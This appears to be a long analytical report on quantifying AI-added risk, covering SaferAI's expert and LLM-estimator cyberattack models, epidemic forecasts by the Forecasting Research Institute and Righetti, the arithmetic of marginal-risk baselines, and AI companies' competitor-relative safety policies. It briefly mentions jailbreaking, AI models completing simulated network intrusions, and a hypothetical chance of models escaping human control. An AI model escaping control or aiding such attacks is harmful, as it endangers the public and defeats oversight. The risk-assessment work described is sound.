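Some participants also felt pressure to raise their answers with each puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. But two members of Group A gave lower final answers for Unbreakable than for Network Tools, although Unbreakable took the fastest human team three times as long. One of them considered it more tedious than creative. These experts were judging how relevant each puzzle was to malware, while the analysts plotted their answers against how long each puzzle took to solve.

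### Nine experts and a whole ransomware attack

For its larger study, published in December 2025, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated how AI would change the ransomware attack on a small company described earlier. Each expert made about 50 best guesses per round and gave a range, a confidence level and a reason for each, for a total of about 200 numbers. The experts worked alone over several weeks, met for an online workshop led by superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts), and then revised their answers alone.

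This design fixed several problems from the pilot by giving the experts far more time, a more detailed scenario and a clear rule for when a task counted as solved. But the group was still small, and SaferAI calls it a convenience sample. People willing to spend weeks on such questions may also differ from the 34 who were unwilling to.

The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the cost of an attack, than for probabilities. Answers about quantities also varied more as the AI became more capable, but answers about probabilities didn't. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, as SaferAI acknowledges. An expert who starts from a 50% chance of success can at most double it, but one who starts from 10 criminal groups can answer 20 or 200. The closer agreement on probabilities therefore doesn't show that the experts knew more about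 them.

The workshop discussion gives better evidence of what they disagreed about:

| Risk factor | Why AI might help a lot | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | New groups could start up using old ransomware code that is publicly available | Newcomers need money and a reputation. The ransomware operation LockBit asked for a deposit of one bitcoin |
| Attempts per group | AI could speed up the slowest work, such as finding flaws and writing code to exploit them | More attacks are riskier, and groups may not want to make them |
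| Gaining administrator rights | Most small companies have badly configured defences, which AI could help attackers navigate | The result depends on the victim's set-up, unless the AI can find unknown flaws |
| Getting the victim to pay | AI could find more damaging data and write more persuasive messages | Company policy often decides, and police have professional negotiators |

Several of these objections concern money, reputation and willingness to take risks. No hacking test measures those, so an expert can't work out how to answer from a better test score.

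### Confident outliers and odd answers

SaferAI also checked whether experts were less sure of their estimates when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, the analysts correlated the width of the range around each best guess with that guess's distance from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always got wider as the guesses got further from the average, and 0 would mean no such pattern. The nine experts' correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

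SaferAI suggests that experts with low scores may be consistently overconfident or underconfident. They may be, but an expert who knows something the others don't should give a narrow range far from the average. The whole group could also be wrong. The scores therefore show that the experts treated disagreement very differently, but not which were more accurate.

One expert gave a figure one-third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. The answer could also be deliberate, if the expert thought the baseline was too high. Such an expert may still expect AI to make things worse, but the calculation would show that factor falling by two-thirds. Because the simulation picks one of the nine experts at random each time, a single odd answer would affect about a ninth of the results at that level of AI skill.

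Another expert gave the same estimate for one factor at all five levels of AI skill. SaferAI notes that this breaks the usual pattern, but it could be a considered view. If a company's finances determine how much ransom it pays, a more skilled hacker may not get more.

When the analysts combined all the human answers, the average loss was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated losses, because a minority of very high results raised it a great deal. With nine experts, those results could come largely from one or two people.

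### How closely do the tests match the attack?

SaferAI linked each risk factor to either Cybench or BountyBench, the test built from real software flaws, but some of the links are weak. For example, the experts had to use an AI model's Cybench score to estimate the chance that a victim would pay, because Cybench's cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well the AI could encrypt the victim's files. SaferAI says neither test is ideal for this factor.

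The experts disagreed more about steps of the attack that the tests matched poorly. The harder BountyBench tasks involve the kind of flaw that lets an attacker break into the company. The experts generally agreed that an AI's ability to solve easy tasks would barely help with the break-in, and that the ability to solve hard ones could bring the chance of success close to 100%. Their estimates varied widely for spreading through the network, which neither test matches well. The probability that the victim would pay was among the most disputed. This pattern covers only a few factors in one study, but it is what we would expect if Group B's argument in the pilot were right.

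The problem could get worse, according to one expert argument. Developers used to get most of a model's abilities from general training on text, so a model that was good at coding was usually good at negotiating too. They now train models more heavily on technical tasks, so a model could become much better at hacking without becoming more persuasive. Its hacking scores would then be a weaker guide to its abilities in the rest of the attack.

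The instruction to assume that one task is the hardest the AI can solve is also unrealistic. The best system on BountyBench in SaferAI's 2025 data solved five tasks, which stood at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the team's difficulty order of 47. It failed many tasks ranked easier than ones it solved. From this record, SaferAI assumed that the system could solve every task up to position 14. The experts' estimates apply to an AI with a clear limit, so analysts have to choose the limit that best represents a real system.

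### Nine kinds of attack

The human experts answered for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, SaferAI used LLM estimators: it prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert looked through the output for implausible values. The results for AI as it stood in October 2025 were:

| Attack | Attacker | Change in expected damage | Who estimated AI's effect |
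|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a company's invoice payments by email fraud | Lone amateur | Largest rise of the nine | LLM |
| Stealing data with bought passwords | One to three people | Rise, with many more attacks but no higher success rate | LLM |
| Stealing passwords to sell | One to three people | Rise | LLM |
| Overloading a bank's or retailer's systems with traffic | Organised criminal group | Rise | LLM |
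| Ransomware against a small company | About ten people | Rise | Humans and LLM |
| Ransomware against a large company | About ten people | Apparent fall | LLM |
| Sabotaging a regional electricity company | Highly capable state-level team | Rise | LLM |
| Sabotaging a multi-state electricity company | Highly capable state-level team | Rise | LLM |
| Stealing weapons designs | Leading state's top cyber unit | Apparent fall | LLM |

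The modelled increases were generally larger for AI that could solve the hardest tasks in both tests. The two apparent falls are partly due to how the LLM estimators stated their ranges. In the one scenario that both human experts and LLM estimators assessed, the human experts expected much larger increases, so the other eight results may be too low.

The dollar figures are very uncertain. Multiplying the baseline estimates for ransomware against small companies gives losses of about $102 million a year. With the AI of October 2025, the most likely loss based on the LLM estimators' answers was $103 million, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that could solve the hardest tasks, the most likely loss rose to $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The extra risk from better AI is small compared with the uncertainty about the total, although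 much of that uncertainty was already in the baseline.

SaferAI found that no single factor dominated the increases across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The five attack steps that stood out were breaking in, running code, gaining administrator rights, spreading through the network, and causing the final damage. In the small-company ransomware model, this result partly follows from the study design, because the team didn't ask about the steps with the highest baselines.

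Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI would let the same attackers take on bigger targets. There was little sign of this for ransomware, where the number of groups attacking large companies barely rose. For electricity companies, stronger AI attracted more attackers to large targets, but successful attacks increased more on small ones. SaferAI describes all these results as illustrative, and they are more useful for seeing how the models behave than for ranking real threats.

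### The puzzles after 2025

SaferAI's "current" AI was a model that solved 55% of the 37 Cybench puzzles its developer tested it on. The human experts had rated only five puzzles, so the team matched the model to the puzzle that the fastest human team had solved in 11 minutes, because the next harder puzzle they had rated was too hard for it. The human experts' estimates for AI in 2025 were therefore based on a somewhat weaker model than the best one available.

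In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 Cybench puzzles it was tested on, in all ten trials. The company concluded that the benchmark was "no longer sufficiently informative" about leading models. *CT0* (2026) covers a longer period, using 33 Cybench puzzles and allowing three attempts at each. The best systems went from solving under 20% of them to over 80% in two years.

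The relevant estimate in the pilot is now the 40–65% for a model that solves every puzzle, which is also the estimate the experts disagreed on most. Two models that both solve every puzzle get the same estimate, so the results can't show whether one is more dangerous. SaferAI chose its tests partly because no model had come close to solving them completely, but that is no longer true of Cybench.

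The newer models also provide some evidence for Group A's view, at least on whether AI can do the work. According to Anthropic, outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The model had to find and combine weaknesses across several machines, which is much closer to the connected work that Group B thought was missing from puzzles.

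It doesn't confirm Group A's 70%. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the same model failed in a simulation of industrial control systems. Anthropic also gave access only to selected partners, whereas the experts had assumed that criminals could use the model freely. That restriction may matter little, because Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. No one has measured how often criminals succeed with either model.

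For its survey on computer worms, GovAI asked experts to assume that the dangerous capability itself was widely available, so their estimates don't become outdated when a model solves a particular set of test puzzles. On that assumption, their median estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Someone still has to decide when a real model has the capability, and the experts disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would then reduce the risk most.

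Testers are also building exercises that look more like real attacks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a benchmark from the testing company Irregular that measures whether AI can run code on a remote machine, gain higher privileges and reach a restricted network. These tasks resemble three steps in SaferAI's ransomware model. Experts who saw the results would have to guess less about the AI's technical skill, but they would still have to judge how real defenders would respond and how many criminals would attempt an attack.

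## What have experts estimated for AI-enabled epidemics?

Experts put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic at a few tenths of a percent a year, and at roughly 1% if AI becomes very good at helping people do laboratory work. These figures come mainly from two studies. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters for the probability directly. Luca Righetti of GovAI calculated a probability for lone attackers from separate factors. The medians are close, but they are for different events, and the studies share people and evidence.

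### Thirteen conditions

Williams and colleagues recruited the 46 experts in the institute's study from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of these, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 knew only biosecurity, and 8 knew only laboratory biology. Some of this recruitment favoured people already interested in AI's biological risks, who may be more worried than other biologists. The other 22 participants were superforecasters.

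Participants estimated the probability of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, both unconditionally and under each of thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities. For each capability, they assumed that AI had achieved a certain test result in the first quarter of 2026, which would leave about two years for people to misuse the capability or prepare for it.

The experts' median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the best virology team on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median was the same under several other conditions, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

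The median expert gave 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, slightly less than for the test result. That is odd because this condition describes a more direct danger. A good test score matters mainly as a sign that AI could help with real laboratory work, which this condition assumes. The order could be justified, since an AI as capable as a top virology team might also help skilled attackers. But the experts may have read both conditions as "AI is now very capable" and raised their forecasts by about the same amount.

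A later survey is another reason to be careful with the 1.5%. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, years before most participants expected. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 forecasters about a slightly broader event that also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Their median for 2028 was still 0.3%, but it should have been closer to 1.5% if they had accepted the earlier panel's conditional forecast. The two panels had different members, so the gap doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent, but it suggests that forecasters can find a test result less alarming once a model has achieved it.

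Evidence of practical help seems to matter more to forecasters. The later panel's median was 1.3% assuming half of the novices in a laboratory trial completed its core tasks, compared with 0.3% if only 5% did. The 1.3% figure is close to the earlier panel's 1.25%, although the trial's tasks fell short of making an influenza virus.

Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the later survey, before forecasters learned the results of the real trial, a quarter of them gave a probability of 0.005% or less for 2028 and another quarter gave 1% or more. Those two figures differ by a factor of 200, while the AI condition in the first study raised the median by a factor of five.

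### The effect of safeguards

Forecasting Research Institute participants also forecast the risk with safeguards in place. Under the condition that half of non-experts could synthesise influenza, the median expert's forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with a package of three measures:

- Frontier models would have to be proprietary, so that outsiders couldn't download and modify them.
- AI companies would protect the models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.
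- Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the AI safeguards. Screening could also stop attackers who never used AI, so some of the fall may have little to do with AI. The 0.4% isn't directly comparable with the original 0.3% either, because the original didn't assume mandatory screening. The 0.4% is also conditional on the measures being in place, so someone who doubts that governments will adopt them could accept it and still expect a much higher risk in 2028.

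### A model of lone attackers

Experts could answer 1.5% in the survey without specifying who would cause the epidemic or how. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built up an estimate for one kind of attacker: an individual, or a group of up to five, who deliberately releases a virus without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The model counts only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people, a tenth of the survey's threshold.

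The model multiplies six factors to get the expected number of deaths per year:

| Factor | What it measures | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | People with the relevant education and enough money | High |
| Laboratory success | Share who could make a virus under good laboratory conditions | Low |
| Operational success | Share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside such a laboratory | Medium |
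| Radicalisation | Share who would try in a given year | Low |
| Escalation | Probability that a release becomes an epidemic | Low |
| Damage | Deaths if it does | High |

The first five factors give the annual probability of an epidemic. Righetti estimated the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else. The second group is far larger than the first but much less skilled, so AI could make a bigger difference to what people in it can do.

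In the main AI scenario, trials show that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points and helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Righetti assumes no new safeguards. The median annual probability of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%), and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000.

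The number of people able to carry out an attack rises about elevenfold, but the probability rises only sevenfold. This is because most of the newly capable people are not biologists with doctorates, and Righetti considers them much less likely to try.

Some of that sevenfold rise comes from more people attempting an attack, rather than from improved skills. Righetti expects more attempts if AI makes success more likely, and so doubles the radicalisation rate for everyone except the biologists with doctorates. Such an increase in attempts is plausible, but neither of the two trials would measure it. Without the doubling, Righetti's central values give a rise of between four- and fivefold.

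The help with planning, by contrast, leaves the operational success rate unchanged. Righetti assumes that this help is roughly offset because the people AI newly enables would be less capable, on average, than those who could have succeeded without AI.

Because the factors multiply, changes in skill and motivation reinforce each other. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their radicalisation rate rises, to one person in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. An evaluator who measures only skill could therefore miss most of the increase.

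Righetti also considers a scenario in which AI or other tools help to discover more dangerous viruses. The annual probability of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 because the epidemics are more severe. Forecasts of whether deaths will pass a fixed threshold would largely not reflect the added severity.

### How many people would try?

The radicalisation rate is one of the hardest factors to estimate. Righetti looked for past attackers who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, and estimated about one attempt a year per 100 million science and engineering graduates. A comparison with plots to assassinate US presidents suggested a rate ten times as high. Survey respondents' estimates for the same group ranged from about 1 to 10,000 per 100 million. Righetti suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question,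 and gave their answers less weight than the historical comparisons.

The final estimate was three attempts a year per 100 million graduates, with a 90% range from 0.3 to 30. The calculation starts from real cases, but it also relies on judgements about which past attackers to count and whether to use assassination plots for comparison. A different analyst could reasonably get a figure several times higher or lower.

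Public records also miss plots that attackers abandoned or that police stopped without publicity. They show roughly one US incident involving ricin, a poison, every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it. If records of epidemic plots are equally incomplete, the historical estimate is too low by a factor of 30. Righetti suggests that government agencies with private information may be able to narrow the range.

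In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) used SaferAI's approach to look for common risk limits for AI companies. They produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks but concluded that the evidence on biology was too thin to support a quantitative limit. Righetti's result is consistent with that conclusion, because the range of 0.15% to 12.75% reflects one researcher's uncertainty and is too wide to show whether the risk would fall above or below most limits.

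### Eleven reviewers

In March and April 2025, six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Righetti deliberately chose experts whose published views differed. The reviewers read a draft of the reasoning, and Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on their answers. They gave a range for each factor, saw the result calculated from their numbers, and then gave an overall estimate, which could differ from that result. They then saw a summary of one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

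SaferAI's researchers have said they would like to collect both detailed and direct estimates from the same people, as this review did. Several reviewers gave estimates that differed from the calculated result, but Righetti found the model a good approximation to their overall views. This agreement only modestly supports breaking the question into factors, because the reviewers could see the calculated result when they gave their own estimates.

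These are the annual probabilities of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Source | Baseline | With AI help in the laboratory and with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| The six experts alone | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |

Righetti calculated each range from the median of the reviewers' low estimates and the median of their high ones, so it shows how uncertain a typical reviewer was. The reviewers differed from one another by more than these ranges suggest, and for several factors some of their individual ranges didn't overlap.

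The experts expected AI to have a smaller effect than Righetti did. Their median for the number of people able to carry out an attack rose from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti's rose from 89,000 to 981,000. Their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year, even though their median probability tripled. The median answer to each question can come from a different expert, so the group's medians don't have to be consistent with each other.

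### Do the two studies support each other?

The survey's rise from 0.3% to 1.5% looks much like Righetti's rise from 0.15% to 1.05%. But the two studies asked different questions:

| | Survey | Lone-attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Any human cause | Deliberate release by one to five people |
| Deaths | More than 100,000 | More than 10,000 |
| Baseline | 2028, with whatever AI progress respondents expected | A typical year, with the capabilities people have now |
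| AI condition | A result on one of several tests or trials | Specified results in two trials |
| Method | Direct forecast | Product of separate factors |

Righetti's lower death threshold makes the event more likely, while the restriction to lone attackers makes it less likely. These differences could roughly cancel out, so the similar medians could be a coincidence.

If most of Righetti's epidemics killed more than 100,000 people, the two baselines together would imply that lone attackers account for nearly half of the survey's 0.3%, leaving the rest to states, larger groups and laboratory accidents. (The Forecasting Research Institute explicitly counted accidental releases as human-caused in its later survey.) Many people might reject that split. For example, someone who thinks accidents are the main danger could accept the 0.3% but find Righetti's 0.15% far too high.

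The studies also overlap in ways that would make their results similar even if both were wrong. Righetti, the second author of the survey by Williams and colleagues, used its answers as evidence for several factors in the model. The institute helped run the review and recommended the five superforecasters based on the quality of their survey answers. All eleven reviewers read Righetti's reasoning before giving their own estimates. Righetti acknowledges the trade-off that reviewers who know more about the model are also more likely to anchor on its author's numbers.

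The overlap is only partial, because the survey's 46 experts made their forecasts without seeing Righetti's estimates, and Righetti gave their answers little weight for radicalisation and escalation, two of the factors with the weakest evidence. Their forecasts are therefore better evidence of what specialists independently believe than the eleven reviewers' views are. The reviewers are more useful for finding mistakes in the model and for showing which assumptions informed people dispute.

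Even completely separate panels would have to rely on much the same history, in which no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic. Adding experts makes the median less sensitive to who takes part, but it can't correct an error that most of them share, such as overestimating how many people want to cause an epidemic.

A second model would be a stronger check if it came from people who hadn't seen the survey or Righetti's draft. They could estimate the total for all human causes and use the survey's threshold of 100,000 deaths, so the results would at least describe the same event. New measurements of the disputed factors would help more. Researchers can test laboratory skill in controlled trials, but they have no comparable way to measure how many people would try to start an epidemic.

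## How is the risk added by AI calculated from two estimates?

Analysts calculate the risk AI adds from estimates of the risk with AI and the baseline risk, either by subtracting the baseline or by dividing by it. The result depends on who gave the two estimates, how wide their ranges are and which comparison world the analysts chose. A poor combination of these can make AI seem to reduce a risk that it actually raises.

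### Difference or ratio?

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic survey is a fivefold increase, or 1.2 percentage points. It sounds much larger as a multiple than in percentage points. Because each of these epidemics would kill more than 100,000 people, the added 1.2 points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths in 2028.

A ratio doesn't measure the amount of added harm unless the baseline is also given. A fivefold rise from one in a million adds only four in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. If heart attacks killed a million people a year and sharks killed ten, a 5% rise would add 50,000 heart attack deaths a year and one shark attack death every two years.

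Ratios also fail when the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody attempts this today, there is no baseline number to multiply, and the modellers have to estimate the number of future attackers directly.

Differences can mislead when they describe one step of an attack. Raising a step's chance of success from 5% to 8% increases successful attacks by 60%, while raising it from 85% to 88% increases them by less than 4%. A difference also carries over any error in the baseline. If the modellers assume twice as many criminal groups as exist, the added damage in dollars will be double the true figure, but the ratio of the two estimates can still be right.

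SaferAI reports the ratio of the mean loss with AI to the mean baseline loss, which makes it easier to see where an increase comes from. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks from 100 to 200 and raises the success rate from 10% to 15%. Successful attacks triple from 10 to 30, because 2 × 1.5 = 3. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, the extra attacks account for 63% of the increase and the better success rate for 37%. The 20 additional successes can't be divided as simply, because more attacks alone would add 10, a better success rate alone would add 5, and the other 5 happen only if both change.

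### The uncertainty of a difference

Call the risk with AI A and the baseline B. In one draw of a simulation, let a be the distance of A from its mean and b the distance of B from its mean. The difference A − B is then a − b away from its own mean. Squaring that distance gives a² + b² − 2ab, and averaging over all draws gives the variance:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of a × b. It is positive when A and B tend to be high or low together, and a positive covariance makes the difference less uncertain.

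Suppose the number of criminal groups is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 60, and each group causes $500,000 of damage a year without AI and $800,000 with it. The baseline damage is then $5 million, $10 million or $30 million a year, and the damage with AI is $8 million, $16 million or $48 million. AI therefore adds $3 million, $6 million or $18 million. The mean increase is $9 million, and its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about $6.5 million.

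Analysts should draw the number of groups once and use it in both worlds. If a simulation drew the number separately for each world, the mean would still be $9 million, but the standard deviation would be about $20 million. In three of the nine possible combinations, AI would appear to reduce the damage only because the world without AI happened to get more groups.

The ratio in this example is 1.6 whatever the number of groups. An expert can be fairly sure how much AI multiplies the damage while having little idea of the total.

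The error bars on SaferAI's uplift charts don't capture this. They show the middle half of the simulated losses with AI, divided by the mean baseline loss. In the example, dividing the three losses with AI by the mean baseline of $15 million would give 0.5, 1.1 and 3.2, even though the uplift is 1.6 in each case. The bars show how uncertain the total loss with AI is, so a bar that extends below 1 doesn't mean AI might reduce the risk.

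### Why both estimates should come from the same expert

An expert's general views also affect both estimates. Someone who thinks would-be terrorists are common will give a high baseline and a high estimate with AI. Subtracting the baseline from the estimate with AI removes much of the effect of that pessimism, but only if the same person gave both.

Even when they do, the order of the calculation matters. Here are invented answers from three experts, chosen to match the survey's medians:

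| | Baseline | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 2 |
| Expert 2 | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.7 points | 6.7 |
| Expert 3 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 |
| **Median** | **0.3%** | **1.5%** | **0.5 points** | **2** |

The median baseline estimate is 0.3% and the median estimate with AI is 1.5%. Subtracting these medians gives an increase of 1.2 percentage points, and dividing them gives a ratio of 5. But calculating the difference and ratio for each expert first gives a median difference of 0.5 percentage points and a median ratio of 2. The results differ because the 0.3% is Expert 2's estimate and the 1.5% is Expert 3's.

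The median risk estimate can be higher with AI than without it when most of the experts think AI reduces the risk. If three experts estimate the risk at 1%, 2% and 3% without AI, and at 10%, 1.9% and 2.9% respectively with AI, two of them expect a reduction, but the median rises from 2% to 2.9%.

Using means avoids the problem for differences, because the mean difference equals the difference between the two means (0.77 points in the table). It doesn't avoid the problem for ratios, where the mean of the three ratios is 3.4 but the ratio of the means is 2.6. A single extreme answer can also change a mean substantially.

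The safest approach is to calculate each person's change first, then report the median and spread of those changes. This is possible with the Forecasting Research Institute's data because it asked the same people for both forecasts. SaferAI's modellers set the baseline themselves, so its data can't be used this way. SaferAI could separate the experts' views of the baseline from their views of AI by also asking each expert for their own baseline, or by asking how much AI would multiply the shared one.

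### Why AI seemed to reduce two risks

In SaferAI's scenarios for espionage and for ransomware against a large company, risk appears to fall with AI, and Murray and colleagues give two reasons for this. LLM estimators supplied the values for the case with AI in both scenarios.

One reason for the lower risk estimates with AI is the LLM estimators' assumption that current AI tools could hinder or mislead attackers. In the ransomware scenario, this assumption applied to the size of the ransom. In the espionage scenario, the estimates for all four main risk factors fell, and small reductions in several factors multiply into a large one. The LLM estimators' reasoning included the caveat that a top state unit could probably limit these problems. Attackers can also stop using a tool that doesn't help, so a large real reduction is hard to believe.

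The other reason is how the LLM estimators set their ranges, which is unrelated to what AI can do. They saw the baseline ranges but often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ones for the world with AI. This lowers the mean when the baseline range extends much further upwards than downwards.

For example, the baseline number of ransomware groups has a most likely value of 10 and limits of 1 and 40, which give a mean of 13.5. Suppose an LLM estimator gives a most likely value of 11 with AI, and limits of 8 and 15. The new mean is (8 + 4 × 11 + 15) / 6, or about 11.2. The most likely value has risen by 10%, but the mean has fallen by 17%. If three factors changed in this way, expected damage would fall by 43%.

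A narrower range would be justified if AI made the number of groups easier to predict, but there is no obvious reason it would. If the LLM's estimate had instead been that AI multiplies the number of groups by 1.1, the analysts could have applied that multiplier to the whole baseline range, raising the mean to about 14.9.

Besides the two scenarios where total risk fell, Murray and colleagues found the same effect on individual factors in three others, where increases in other factors outweighed it. The calculated increases in total risk for those three are therefore probably too small. Wide, skewed ranges inflate the calculated increase, which may explain part of the much larger uplift that the human experts' answers implied for ransomware against small companies.

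### Compared with what?

AI companies usually call the risk added relative to a baseline "marginal risk". A baseline without useful AI, like SaferAI's, shows how much risk AI as a whole adds. A company deciding whether to release a model may instead want a baseline that includes the AI people can already use, which shows what the release would change. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently specify which of these baselines they mean. Some comparisons instead use human performance, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model.

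The choice can matter more than the expert estimates. Suppose the annual probability of some disaster is 0.3% without AI, and ten successive models each add 0.12 points, bringing it to 1.5%. The tenth model's added risk could then be any of these:

| Baseline | Risk in the comparison world | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful AI | 0.30% | 1.20 points | 5 |
| The nine earlier models | 1.38% | 0.12 points | 1.09 |
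| A competitor's equivalent model is already out | 1.50% | None | 1 |

All ten models would pass a rule that allowed each release to add up to 0.2 points over existing AI. Ratios would make the trend look even safer, because the first model raises the risk by 40% and the tenth by only 9%, although both add the same amount. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk grows without anyone detecting it.

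Analysts could detect such a build-up using SaferAI's estimates for several levels of AI capability, because they can compare a new model with both the original baseline and an earlier level.

Comparing a model with existing AI is still useful. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) adds little risk if it only lets people do what they can already do cheaply with other tools. Strict safeguards on that model might be expensive without protecting anyone. But the framework notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

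The zero in the table's last row is the hardest to defend. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that a second dangerous model adds no misuse risk only if attackers know about the first one, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold because models with different strengths can do more harm together. A second model also exposes more people to accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escaped would be almost 2%.

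A company would also have to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well that model's safeguards work. Companies find this hard to establish even for their own models, and they have a commercial reason to conclude that a competitor is less careful.

### What company policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found that at least six referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models:

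| Company | Policy in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Might adjust security if a model was no more capable than public models with weaker security |
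| Meta | Counted a model as critical only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considered what a model added to public research and existing tools |

OpenAI set the most detailed conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm the competitor's action, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's policy was less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered the company's score for defining acceptable risk after the company's September update allowed it to justify deployment by comparing itself with competitors.

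Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, with an exception for cases where competitors were careless. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

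Under the new policy, if Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to proceed, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what benefits justify continuing. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. For new chemical and biological weapons, the policy suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so that the baseline doesn't rise with each release.

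Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could weaken if competitors did less. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund were critical at first, but came to think that admitting the constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. Under the old exception, Anthropic would have had an incentive to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't.

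OpenAI has also adopted a fixed baseline for one kind of risk. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company assesses whether a model helps novices create known biological or chemical threats more than the tools available in 2021 would. Its older Preparedness Framework, which contained the 2025 competitor clause, remained in force. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

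### Is marginal risk an excuse?

David Krueger, an AI researcher and founder of the non-profit Evitable, objects to assessing AI by the risk it adds. In the newsletter *The Real AI*, Krueger compares AI developers to a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, and argues that this would be unacceptable even if another laboratory were equally careless. Some courts would apply similar reasoning when a worker develops cancer after asbestos exposure at several mines, holding every negligent employer liable even if exposure at the other mines alone would have caused the cancer.

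Krueger also argues that developers can make any increase look small by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by about 10%, although each company can say that its own increase was small. Since there are only about three to ten leading developers, one developer's share of a risk of human extinction could still be far too high.

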